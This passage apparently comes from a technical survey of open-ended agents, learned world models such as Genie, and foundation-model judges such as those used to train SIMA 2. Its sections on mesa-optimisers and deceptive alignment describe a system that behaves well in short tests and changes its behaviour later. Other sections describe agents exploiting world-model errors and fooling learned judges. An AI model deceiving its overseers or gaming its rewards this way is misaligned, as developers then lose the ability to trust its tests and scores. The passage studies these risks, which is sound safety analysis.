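| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million parameters (41 to 533 million for the whole agent) | Higher scores, with a steeper gain when the agent has more trials |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, even on five-trial episodes of at most 1,500 steps |
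| Number of tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher scores from the larger pool, especially for the larger of two networks |
| Trials per training episode | Up to 6 or up to 24 | With 6, no further improvement after 13 trials; with 24 and a longer memory, improvement over more than 30 minutes |

The relation between network size and score is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, which suggests a power law, but the sizes differ by a factor of only 44, a short range for establishing one. Larger networks were also not always better for a fixed amount of computation. On one compute budget, the best network had 57 million Transformer parameters, because the largest could be trained for only 5 billion steps, compared with 97 billion for the smallest. The benefit of size also depended on the variety of worlds. When every task took place in the same empty room, networks with more than 42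 million parameters did worse, though the agents in that comparison had different teachers.

Larger networks and longer memories help the Adaptive Agent most in later trials. If this pattern holds, a one-trial test will miss more of an agent's behaviour as developers scale the agent up.

### Why a first trial says little about a tenth

Two copies of AdA with the same weights and stated goal can behave differently on the second trial in the same world because they had different experiences on the first. In *Wrong Pair Disappears*, one copy might face the yellow pyramid and run into the dead end, while the other faces the black pyramid and makes the cube straight away. Random starting directions and randomness in the agent's own choices are enough to cause this. Bauer and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a single run's score on one task could reach 0.43, on a scale of roughly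 0 to 1. They had to average 50 runs to reduce it to 0.06.

Performance can improve a lot between trials. On the Key-to-Door task in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), agents with several kinds of memory succeeded on about 15% of first attempts and more than 80% of ninth attempts, because they reused what they had learned about the layout. An agent with only a short buffer stayed near its first-attempt rate. Someone who tested only first attempts would have concluded that all these agents usually fail.

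These figures measure skill, but behaviour that looks like a goal can also change between trials. For example, the agent that has to hold a purple sphere while another player walks to it could be given AdA's kind of memory. In the first trial, it would search for the sphere. By the third, it would have seen the other player reach the sphere twice, so it would follow that player to save time. A tester couldn't tell from this whether following had become the agent's goal or was just a sensible means, given what it had seen. The tester could check by continuing the episode and sending the other player somewhere else. An agent that wants the sphere should stop following after a trial or two without reward. Continued following would show a different problem that the first trial did not reveal.

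AdA has this kind of ambiguous habit. In two probe tasks, the path forks towards a yellow cube on the right and a black cube on the left, and only the goal cube differs between the tasks. With few trials, AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube, and it tended to walk to the black one. Bauer and colleagues suggest that it had learned a bias towards either black cubes or the left. Swapping the cubes would distinguish between these explanations. When a person or a fine-tuned agent controlled AdA for the first trial and walked to the yellow cube, AdA went there by itself on the second.

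AdA had never trained with demonstrations, but it still did better on the median probe task after seeing one, regardless of the number of trials. This is useful, but it also means that whoever controls the early part of an episode has some control over how the agent behaves in the rest. This influence doesn't change the weights, and it disappears when the memory is wiped. Developers can therefore always return the agent to a known starting state, but it then loses what it has learned about the task.

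An agent that receives the number of remaining trials could also behave differently in a short test than in a long deployment. Bauer and colleagues compared AdA's first-trial scores when it had one trial and when it had eight, and found them almost identical. This is mildly reassuring, though different behaviour can produce equal scores. Bauer and colleagues also point out that their training method may have discouraged AdA from giving up early reward to gather information, which another method might not do.

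### The argument that a trained system may search for its own ends

Training produced an agent, AdA, that itself learns. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can go further and produce an *optimiser*, which they define as a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a system a *mesa-optimiser* when training produces it, and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

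They expect varied tasks to favour internal search. Training can spend its effort on habits that suit each situation, or on a general ability to work out what to do. In their toy model, training picks the amount of internal search $x$ that gives the most total effort per situation:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

$P$ is the total effort available to training, $f(x)$ is the training effort needed to build in an ability to search with effort $x$, and $N$ is the number of situations. Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$. With 10 situations, the best $x$ is 5, and each situation gets 1,002.5 units of effort, nearly all from ready-made habits. With 1,000 situations, habits alone would supply only 10 units each, so it is better to put all the training effort into search, which supplies 100 units each.

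The pool of 25 billion tasks resembles the second case less than its size suggests, because the model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. XLand tasks share a lot, such as walking, carrying and the rule that two objects may react when they meet, so the effective $N$ is much smaller. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a sketch with questionable assumptions. They also argue, independently of the model, that memory makes search easier to learn because it lets a network store intermediate results and compute for longer. Of the machine learning research they knew in 2019, they judged that memory-based meta-reinforcement learning came closest to producing mesa-optimisers. AdA belongs to this tradition.

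The other half of the argument is that the network may learn the wrong objective. Several objectives can earn the same reward in training, as with the purple sphere, and Hubinger and colleagues add that the wrong one may be easier to learn. If every door in the training mazes is red, for example, the network can use a simple proxy such as redness without having to compute what leads to reward.

One of their cases fits adaptive agents particularly well. A mesa-objective might be achievable both by a simple strategy that the developers would approve of and by a complicated one that they would not. The system may use the simple strategy until it has run long enough to find the complicated one. Such a system would pass every short test, and its behaviour would later change without any update to its weights.

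Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves well during training so that training won't change that objective. To do this, the system must have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, have some model of the training process, and expect the threat of modification to end. AdA's training gives little reason for any of these to develop. Its tasks last a few minutes at most, nothing it does in one episode carries over to the next, and its discounted return favours early reward.

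AdA supports one part of the argument by providing good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning, with varied tasks and a memory, can produce a system that learns for itself. It is not evidence that such a system develops an independent objective. AdA receives a new goal in each episode and mostly achieves it, so any search it performs may well be for ways to reach that goal. Its bias towards black cubes is the closest thing to a competing aim, but one demonstration removes it, so it looks more like a default guess. However, it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether AdA searches internally at all.

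### What such agents compute internally

Studies of smaller agents have had mixed results. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Although nobody had built planning into the agent, they found plans in its internal activity, and altering those plans changed its behaviour accordingly. The way the agent formed plans resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards at once. So ordinary reinforcement learning can produce internal search, at least in a puzzle that rewards thinking ahead. However, the agent was not meta-trained, and the result doesn't show that it was searching for anything except a solution to the puzzle.

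Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer Transformer to adapt in context, choosing the best action in unfamiliar mazes from a record of another agent's exploration. In a five-by-five grid, it took shortcuts it had never seen in over 60% of tests, against 2% for a chance policy. It appeared to work out the direction of the goal and head that way rather than plan a path, because it still chose correctly when they blocked its access to memories of the places between its position and the goal. In branching mazes, it marked the memories on the route to the reward as it read them in, then looked up the marks when it had to act.

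Fang and Rajan conclude that neither standard value learning nor path planning describes the network. It is debatable whether the network counts as an optimiser, since marking a route backwards from the reward is rather like doing the search in advance. Their network learned from examples of correct actions, whereas AdA learned from reward. Earlier researchers had inferred planning from the clever behaviour of meta-trained agents, and the study still gives reason to be cautious about that inference.

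An agent can learn the best possible policy while its internal states differ from the beliefs of an ideal reasoner. Researchers had already found this in agents trained with RL², the method AdA builds on. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) recalls this result and tests a remedy, training the network to predict its observations as well. In a simple gambling task, the network's internal states then came closer to the ideal beliefs. If this worked at AdA's scale, it could make an agent's inferences during an episode easier to read, though not necessarily its goals.

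*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that a simplified Transformer block can carry out standard reinforcement learning algorithms on the contents of its memory. Networks that Liang and Lai trained on small random tasks developed the structure described in the proof. Such a network uses the rewards recorded in its memory to improve its policy, so anyone who can alter that memory can change what the network learns to do.

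*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a history that still ends with AdA, and newer work has concentrated on the agent's memory. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026), a network condenses the agent's long history into a fixed number of entries, and condenses them again whenever the space fills up. This lets the agent draw on much older experience without needing more memory. It may also make the agent harder to monitor, because after several rounds of condensing, an entry no longer corresponds to a particular event that a tester could look up.

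## Worlds generated by learned models such as Genie

XLand runs on a game engine, which keeps an exact record of the world. For example, the record might show that the purple sphere is at certain coordinates, that player 2 is holding it, and that the floor beneath them is yellow. Human-written rules update the record, and the engine draws the agent's view from it. A learned world model such as Genie has no such record. It predicts each image from recent images and the agent's latest action, then uses that prediction as part of the input for the next one. If the agent turns away from the sphere and then turns back, the network has to generate the scene without any stored coordinates for the sphere.

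Learned models such as Genie make worlds much easier to create and more varied. XLand's designers had to build every cube and gadget, whereas Genie can turn a sentence or a photograph into a forest or a kitchen. But developers no longer know exactly what happened in the world, and an agent can learn habits that work only because of the model's mistakes.

### How the first Genie learned to simulate games

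Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained *Genie* on internet videos of people playing 2D platform games. They filtered 55 million 16-second clips down to 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours. The videos don't record which buttons the players pressed. Earlier world models usually needed that information, because a model has to learn what each action does before anyone can play in the world it generates. Genie infers the actions from the video frames, using three networks.

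The *video tokeniser* compresses the video by replacing small patches of each frame with codes from a fixed set of 1,024. It learns by turning the codes back into video and comparing the result with the original.

The *latent action model* infers what the player did. Suppose a character is standing at the edge of a gap. In the next frame it may be in the air or one step to the left, and the earlier frames don't settle which. An encoder $E$ looks at the earlier frames and the next one, and passes on a single code. A decoder $D$ then has to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the codes alone:

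$$a_t=E(x_1,\dots,x_{t+1}),\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=D(x_1,\dots,x_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is frame $t$, $\hat x_{t+1}$ is the reconstruction, and $a_t$ is one of only eight codes. Because there are so few codes, each has to encode the most useful information that earlier frames don't contain. Over millions of clips, one code comes to represent a jump and another a step to the left. Training doesn't force a code to describe the player's action, but in platform games the player's movement is usually the change that matters most.

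The *dynamics model* predicts the next frame, and accounts for 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters. In training it receives video codes with at least half of them hidden, along with the inferred actions, and learns to fill in the gaps. Play then works like this:

1. The player supplies a starting picture, and the tokeniser turns it into codes.
2. The player picks one of the eight actions. At first nobody knows what each one does, so the player has to try them out.
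3. The dynamics model fills in the codes for the next frame over 25 passes, with some random choice among the likely ones.
4. The tokeniser's decoder turns the codes into a picture, and the codes become input for the next step.

In a game engine, pressing a button has an effect because a programmer made it so. Bruce and colleagues had to measure whether Genie's actions did anything. They generated each video once with the inferred actions and once with random ones, and compared both with the real video:

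$$\Delta_t\,\text{PSNR}=\text{PSNR}(x_t,\hat x_t)-\text{PSNR}(x_t,\hat x'_t)$$

PSNR is a standard measure of how closely two images match, $\hat x_t$ is the frame generated with the inferred actions, and $\hat x'_t$ is the frame generated with random actions. A result near zero would mean that the actions make no difference. A 2.5-billion-parameter version of Genie scored 1.91 on platform games. A variant whose latent action model took the compressed codes as input instead of the original images scored 1.33, although its videos were slightly more realistic by the usual measure. A generated world can therefore look more realistic even though an agent's actions affect it less.

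Genie could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at its training speed of ten frames per second. It generated about one frame per second. Bruce and colleagues also warn that it can generate unrealistic futures.

The Genie paper includes one experiment with an agent, in a platform game called CoinRun that was almost certainly absent from the training videos. The latent action model labelled videos of expert play with its action codes, and a policy learned to predict the expert's next code. A small set of recordings with real button presses was then used to translate the codes into buttons. With as few as 200 expert samples for the translation, the policy did as well as one that had learned from the expert's real actions. The result shows that the action codes are meaningful, but the agent never practised in a world that Genie generated, so the experiment did not test whether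 such worlds are useful for training.

### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

The later models are 3D, last longer and respond faster. The table combines DeepMind's own descriptions with the dates and limits of the public releases:

| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Consistency | 16 frames of memory | Up to a minute; most examples last 10 to 20 seconds | A few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute | Between one and "a few" minutes, depending on the source |
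| Control | Eight learned actions | Keyboard and mouse | Navigation, and text prompts that trigger events | Navigation, and free-form text edits during play |
| Speed | About 1 frame per second | Real time only at reduced quality | 24 frames per second | Real time, with sound |
| Access | None | None | A small group of academics and creators, then US subscribers | Trusted testers, then subscribers |
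| Agent or robot experiment | Imitation of expert videos | SIMA follows instructions | SIMA pursues several goals | A simulated robot follows a written plan |

Generated worlds are hard to sustain for long because each frame builds on earlier ones. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that inaccuracies tend to accumulate. They add that if a user returns to a place after a minute, Genie 3 has to refer back to what it generated a minute earlier, and it has to do this several times per second as new inputs arrive.

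The public versions are more limited than the research demonstrations. Google opened Genie 3 to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 29 January 2026, with sessions lasting 60 seconds (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). It later gave AI Ultra subscribers access to Genie 4 and raised the session length to three minutes (Google, *Genie 4 is now available*). Mynavi News dates that release to 18 November (2026, *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応*).

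Sources give conflicting durations for Genie 4. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives "a few minutes" for continuous interaction, The Indian Express gives two minutes for a consistent scene, and Mynavi News gives about one minute, citing the official model page. Google recommends the older Genie 3 to users who want longer runs. Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift, especially in long sessions or after several complicated edits. Interactions between several independent agents remain an open problem, as in Genie 3.

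DeepMind's claims about training agents go further than its demonstrations. Parker-Holder and colleagues call Genie 2 "the path to solving a structural problem of training embodied agents safely", but they show SIMA, an agent that had already learned to follow instructions in other 3D games, opening a red or a blue door on request. They also used SIMA to test the generated world, having it walk behind a house to check whether the world stayed consistent. The Genie 3 experiment had SIMA carry out longer sequences of actions, with the stated purpose of checking that the worlds would be compatible with future training. With Genie 4, DeepMind still lists agents learning new skills in generated worlds as a future application, although SIMA 2 has already practised in Genie 3 worlds.

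### What a tester loses without a true state

XLand's software can look up whether an agent is holding the purple sphere. In a Genie world, a person or a program has to judge this from the image. If the image shows the agent's hand in front of the sphere, there is no further fact about whether the agent is holding it.

Keeping track of things outside the picture is a bigger problem. Willison (2024) describes an extreme case in Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft in which a network generates each frame from the one before. If the player looks straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis loses the player's location and produces a new world. In an article on Genie 3, heise online reported that GameNGen, a Google model that imitates Doom, loses track of out-of-sight enemies and remaining ammunition within seconds.

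An agent could learn to exploit this. Suppose it is rewarded for escaping from a monster in a world like Oasis. Running away takes skill, but looking at the floor for a moment is easy and makes the monster disappear. The agent would get a high return and seem very good at escaping, but in a real game the monster would catch it while it looked at the floor.

Genie 3's visual memory is much longer than that, but still short compared with the Adaptive Agent's. The agent's memory would cover all of a four-minute episode, but the world model's would cover only the last minute. The agent could return to where it left the sphere, find a cube there, and be unable to tell whether it had misremembered.

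Replaying a scene is also harder. To compare two versions of an agent, a tester needs to put both in the same situation. Genie 1 generates frames with some randomness, so the same starting picture and actions can lead to different worlds. An exact replay would require the same weights, starting picture, actions, prompts and random numbers, and hardware that always gives identical results. DeepMind's announcements of Genie 3 and Genie 4 do not describe an exact replay feature.

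Genie 4 adds another source of variation. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that Gemini monitors and steers the scene between the user's inputs. If a later version of an agent does better than an earlier one, the reason might be that Gemini steered the scene differently.

One clear advantage of generated worlds for testing is that a tester can change a scenario by describing the change in text. To find out whether the purple-sphere agent merely follows the other player, an XLand tester needs a co-player that goes to the yellow cube instead. In Genie 4, the tester could type that the other person walks to the yellow cube, and could repeat the test in a warehouse, a street and a hospital. Parker-Holder and Fruchter mention such "what if" scenarios as a way for agents to learn to handle the unexpected. Interactions between several agents are a known weakness,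 so the tester would have to watch each recording to check that the other person went to the cube.

### The agent that learned to put out fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known case of an agent exploiting a learned world. The paper uses a level of Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs from monsters across the room. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the level.

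Two networks learned from 10,000 recorded games of random play. The first learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. The second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die, given the action and its own running summary of the game so far. Together, they could simulate the game. A very small controller, with 1,088 parameters, then learned to survive by training entirely inside this simulation.

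In early experiments the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither effect exists in the real game. The second network had learned from random play how fireballs behave, and the controller steered it into situations where its predictions were wrong.

Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could also see the second network's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. An agent in a Genie world sees only the pictures, which should make such tricks harder to find. They are still possible, since looking at the floor in Oasis requires no access to the model's internal state.

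The reward in this experiment was correct, because Ha and Schmidhuber wanted the agent to survive. The fault was in the generated world, but the training record still shows success, as it does in specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes an agent trained in a world model as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness. Their second network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often the simulation picks an unlikely one. At a high temperature, fireballs move less predictably and a trick that depends on one particular error is less reliable. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tried each of them in the real game:

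| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

A developer who saw only the scores in the model would have chosen the controller trained at 0.10, which was the worst of the five in the real game and no better than random play. The gap between its scores in the model and in the real game is not entirely due to exploitation. At 0.10 the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so the controller had no reason to learn to dodge. An agent can thus fail to learn a skill because the model leaves out the danger that requires it.

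The table also shows that training in an inaccurate generated world can work. The model could not keep track of how many monsters there were, but a controller trained in it at a temperature of 1.15 still beat the leaderboard. So a world model only has to be accurate about the things that the reward depends on, in the situations that the agent will seek out.

Ha and Schmidhuber found the right temperature for their world model by running each controller 100 times in the real Doom game. Such runs are harmless in a game, but with a robot they are the dangerous part of training that the generated world was supposed to replace.

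### More data, or a shorter leash

For harder problems, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating a cycle in which the agent acts in the real environment, the world model learns from what happened, and the agent trains in the improved model. If the agent has learned to extinguish fireballs in the model, its next run in the real game supplies examples of fireballs that keep coming. They also suggested rewarding the agent for going where the model predicts badly, so that it collects the most useful data. Both ideas require regular contact with the real environment.

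*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the real game during training. Its world model learned from recordings of people playing, and the agent then practised only inside that model. In the real game, it obtained diamonds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It was the first agent to do this from recordings alone.

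When Dreamer 4 practises in its learned world, it is also penalised for straying far from the behaviour in the recordings. This probably makes it less likely to exploit the world model's errors, because the model was trained on many examples of what people normally do and few of anything else. Dreamer 4's success in collecting diamonds in Minecraft shows that skills from a learned world can carry over to the real game, at least for a single game with many recordings.

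Penalising unfamiliar behaviour would probably not protect an open-ended agent in the same way. Its developers want it to discover behaviour that nobody has recorded, which a strong penalty would prevent. A weak penalty would let the agent reach places where the world model is unreliable.

An automatic curriculum could make this worse if, like the Adaptive Agent's, it favours tasks whose return the agent predicts badly. In XLand, these are likely to be tasks the agent is still learning, but in a generated world they could equally be tasks where objects keep vanishing, which no agent can predict. The curriculum might then fill training with the world model's worst errors. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with Genie, and filtering out inconsistent scenes might prevent it.

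### From generated worlds to robots

DeepMind describes Genie 4 as a source of "safe, infinitely variable simulations". They are clearly safe in one sense, because a robot arm that swings too far in a generated kitchen breaks nothing real. The arm can also practise handling hot oil with small children in the room, which no responsible developer would allow in reality. NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Genie 4, An AI That Builds Interactive Worlds* (2026) reports that Google sees the model as a way to test how robots behave before they operate in the real world.

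TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications* (2025) takes the opposite view. Genie 3 sometimes shows people walking backwards, and the article argues that worlds with unreliable physics cannot be trusted to train agents for the real one. Put so generally, this is too strong, since the Doom controller did well after training in a world that got the monsters wrong. Whether an error matters depends on whether the agent can gain from it, and on what happens when it tries the same thing in reality. Some invented cases for a household robot show the range:

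| Error in the generated world | Habit that earns reward | Result in a real home | Would a short test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand can pass through the edge of a shelf | Reaching straight through the shelf | The arm hits the shelf | Yes, at the first attempt |
| Objects behind the robot vanish | Clearing the table by dropping things behind it | Broken plates on the floor | Only if the tester looks behind the robot |
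| People always step out of the way | Never slowing down near people | The robot hits someone who doesn't see it coming | Probably not |

The robot in the first row resembles the low-temperature Doom controllers, which failed almost at once in the real game. The robots in the other two rows would be more dangerous because they remain competent. They can still clear the table and cross the room, and may do so for weeks before encountering a person they would harm.

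Agents can also learn false lessons from hand-built simulators, as they did from XLand, where every pit had a way out. But a developer can find that rule in XLand's code. If people in Genie's worlds always stepped aside, that regularity would be somewhere in the model's billions of weights, and developers would have to discover it by experiment.

There is still little evidence on robots themselves. Bruce and colleagues trained a smaller Genie on robot videos, and it learned consistent actions, such as moving the arm up, down and left, and how a bag of crisps deforms when the arm grips it. They did not train a robot in this model. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which the Gemini 4 Argon model writes a step-by-step plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while Genie 4 generates the scene. In one demonstration, according to Mynavi News, a simulated Apollo humanoid plays checkers.

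This set-up has a weakness when used for training. In the checkers demonstration, Genie 4 receives a description of what the robot is about to do, whereas Genie 3 never received the agent's goal. Genie 4 may then show the robot picking up the piece because the description mentions it, even if the real motors could not do it. Another sample prompt on DeepMind's page describes a robot arm that drips liquid into a lab plate and triggers tiny electric sparks. The sparks are harmless in a video, but a robot trained in that world might learn that pipettes make sparks.

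None of DeepMind's announcements for Genie 2, 3 or 4 reports a robot that learned a skill in a generated world and then performed it in the real one. Before trying this with a machine that could hurt someone, developers could test the trained policy in a conventional simulator. There they can check the true positions of objects and people, and behavior that relies on Genie's errors should stop working.

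## Models that set the tasks and judge success

In XLand, reward code can check a record of the world's state. Genie worlds have no such record, and outsiders can rarely access the state of a commercial video game. Developers can instead show a recording of the agent's attempt to a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model such as Gemini, and ask whether the agent succeeded. They can also ask a foundation model what the agent should try next. Nobody then has to write individual tasks or rewards, and training can continue in any world the models can interpret.

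When a model judges success from a video, the reward is only as good as that judgement. An agent trained on this reward learns to do what the model judges to be success, which is not always what the task required.

### How SIMA 2 practises

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, that Google DeepMind trained further to play 3D games. It receives the picture on the screen and produces key presses, mouse movements and text. Two more Gemini models run its practice:

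1. The task setter follows the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from where it is. It can change the instruction while the agent plays.
2. The agent makes an attempt.
3. The reward model receives a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, which covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
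4. The attempt and its score go into a store of experience, which the developers use to train the next version of the agent.
5. The task setter can receive the agent's evaluation results and direct further practice at its weaker skills.

The researchers used a small set of examples to adjust the rubric until its scores matched people's choices between the two recordings in each pair. They don't report an error rate for the resulting judge.

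### The gains in ASKA and Genie 3

The main test was in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. Google DeepMind first used a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or opening a workshop's menu, to measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks. The original agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of these tasks. After several rounds of practice, the agent scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

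The same Gemini judge produced both the training scores and these results, so the scores would also have risen if the agent had only become better at satisfying the judge. The comparison with people also has a problem, because the rubric covers directness and a person who looks around before completing a task may score lower than an agent that goes straight to it.

A second experiment, in which Gemini chose the tasks, gives better evidence. Gemini was told to favour skills that matter for progress in the game. SIMA 2 initially struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, and Gemini concentrated on it until the agent had learned to use it. The researchers then guided the agent through a new game, where it built a shelter within an hour and progressed much further than the original SIMA 2. This result doesn't depend on the judge, since anyone can check whether the agent built a shelter, but it comes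 from a single game played under human direction.

In Genie 3, the agent practised in generated cities and then attempted tasks in generated natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks. The tasks mainly involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Gemini apparently scored these attempts too, so the higher landscape scores could partly reflect habits that mislead Gemini in any environment.

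### What people still contribute

In its announcement, Google DeepMind says that this cycle works "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". That describes only the practice phase. Most of the data in SIMA 2's earlier training came from recordings of people playing. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, while others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other playing. The agent was then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with programmed checks, many of them suggested by people.

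The agent needed people to teach it to play first. Google DeepMind found that, without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time on the programmed tests in the agent's training games, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded 7.0% of the time. The self-improvement loop has therefore been shown to work only for an agent that already had this training.

SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks that take many steps and require checking whether the goal has been met. It has a short memory and struggles with precise control and with understanding complex scenes visually. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called the result interesting and described real-time play from visual input alone as "hard mode". A model that judges success also has to understand complex scenes and check whether a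 goal has been met, though it doesn't have to act in real time.

### OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

A task setter can easily produce endless pointless tasks. For example, an agent could learn to kick a ball into a goal from a thousand slightly different positions and gain very little. Earlier researchers tried to define interestingness with formulas, but algorithms scored well on them without producing anything interesting. *OMNI* (2023) instead used a language model to judge interestingness, on the theory that training on human writing teaches a model what people find interesting. OMNI could choose only among a narrow range of environments.

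*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write the environments as well. One model reads descriptions of similar earlier tasks, both solved and failed, and proposes a new task. Another writes Python code that builds the world, computes the reward and checks for success. A further check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. A simulated robot then trains on the task. If the robot fails, a language model can revise the code, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward.

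In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. A longer run of 200 iterations produced tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers, none of which appeared in the three starting tasks. The researchers trained no robots in the longer run, because they assumed every task would be solved. The longer run therefore shows how varied the generated tasks were, but not whether a robot could have learned them.

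OMNI-EPIC keeps the success check separate from the reward. If the task is to run forward, the robot might be rewarded for speed and regular leg movements, while the check tests only whether it got past a certain point. Faldor and colleagues argue that this makes the check harder to exploit, since the robot doesn't learn from it directly. But the check still influences learning indirectly, because each new task starts from a policy that passed an earlier check. A policy that passed by mistake can therefore be reused in later tasks.

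In a study, the verdicts of 50 participants matched the success check 72.7% of the time. The researchers had also considered a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, but preliminary tests suggested that such models were not yet accurate enough.

### Generated environments for language-model agents

Developers now use similar methods to train language-model agents that work with software tools. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this work, cites POET. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports generating 1,040 environments for 80 dollars in model fees, or about 8 cents each. A person would need hours per task. In its system, one model interprets the request, a second writes the environment, and a third checks it. If an environment fails the checks, the system tries up to three more times before it discards the task.

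Other systems create environments that target an agent's weaknesses. *TRACE* (2026) prompts a model to create an environment, with rewards, that teaches a skill the agent lacks. The prompt describes the agent's current mistakes and the correct behaviour.

*Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 generated environments for everyday situations, each with its own code and database. If an agent has to cancel an order, for example, the reward function can check whether the order's database entry has changed. Agents trained only in these environments generalised well to three outside benchmarks, according to the paper. The database gives an exact record, which a Genie world lacks, though a model may still write a check that looks at the wrong entry.

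### What a 5% error does to the training data

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a new task and 10 of them truly succeed. The judge accepts all 10. It also wrongly accepts 5% of the 90 failures, which is 4.5 on average. Of the 14.5 accepted attempts, 4.5 are false successes, or 31%. In general,

$$\text{false share}=\frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that truly succeed, $s$ is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the share of failures that it accepts. The table gives the false share for this judge and for a weaker one:

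| Attempts that truly succeed | Judge accepts every success and 5% of failures | Judge accepts 77% of successes and 23% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 23% |
| 25% | 13% | 47% |
| 10% | 31% | 73% |
| 1% | 83% | 97% |

A judge that is good enough for a task the agent has nearly mastered can be useless for one it has just started. This is a problem for open-ended learning because the curriculum is designed to select tasks that the agent can't yet do reliably.

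The result of the second round depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose the next version of the agent copies the accepted attempts perfectly, so 31% of its own attempts are failures. If the judge's mistakes are random, it will reject 95% of these failures, and only about 2% of the attempts it accepts in the second round will be failures.

But suppose the judge always accepts one kind of failure, such as an agent that stands with its hand in front of the purple sphere without holding it. The copied failures are all of this kind, so the judge accepts every attempt in the second round. The logged success rate is then 100%, but the true rate is 69% and doesn't improve in further rounds. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, since covering the sphere earns the same reward as holding it and may be easier to learn. This is a form of specification gaming in which the flaw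 is in a learned judge instead of in code.

### How often judges are wrong

The largest of these tests, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), gave 13 models recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, the same as the weaker judge in the table above.

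Many of the errors look systematic. The judges did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on such assembly tasks. Eleven models all misjudged the same 59 attempts, excluding two that answered "failure" to almost everything.

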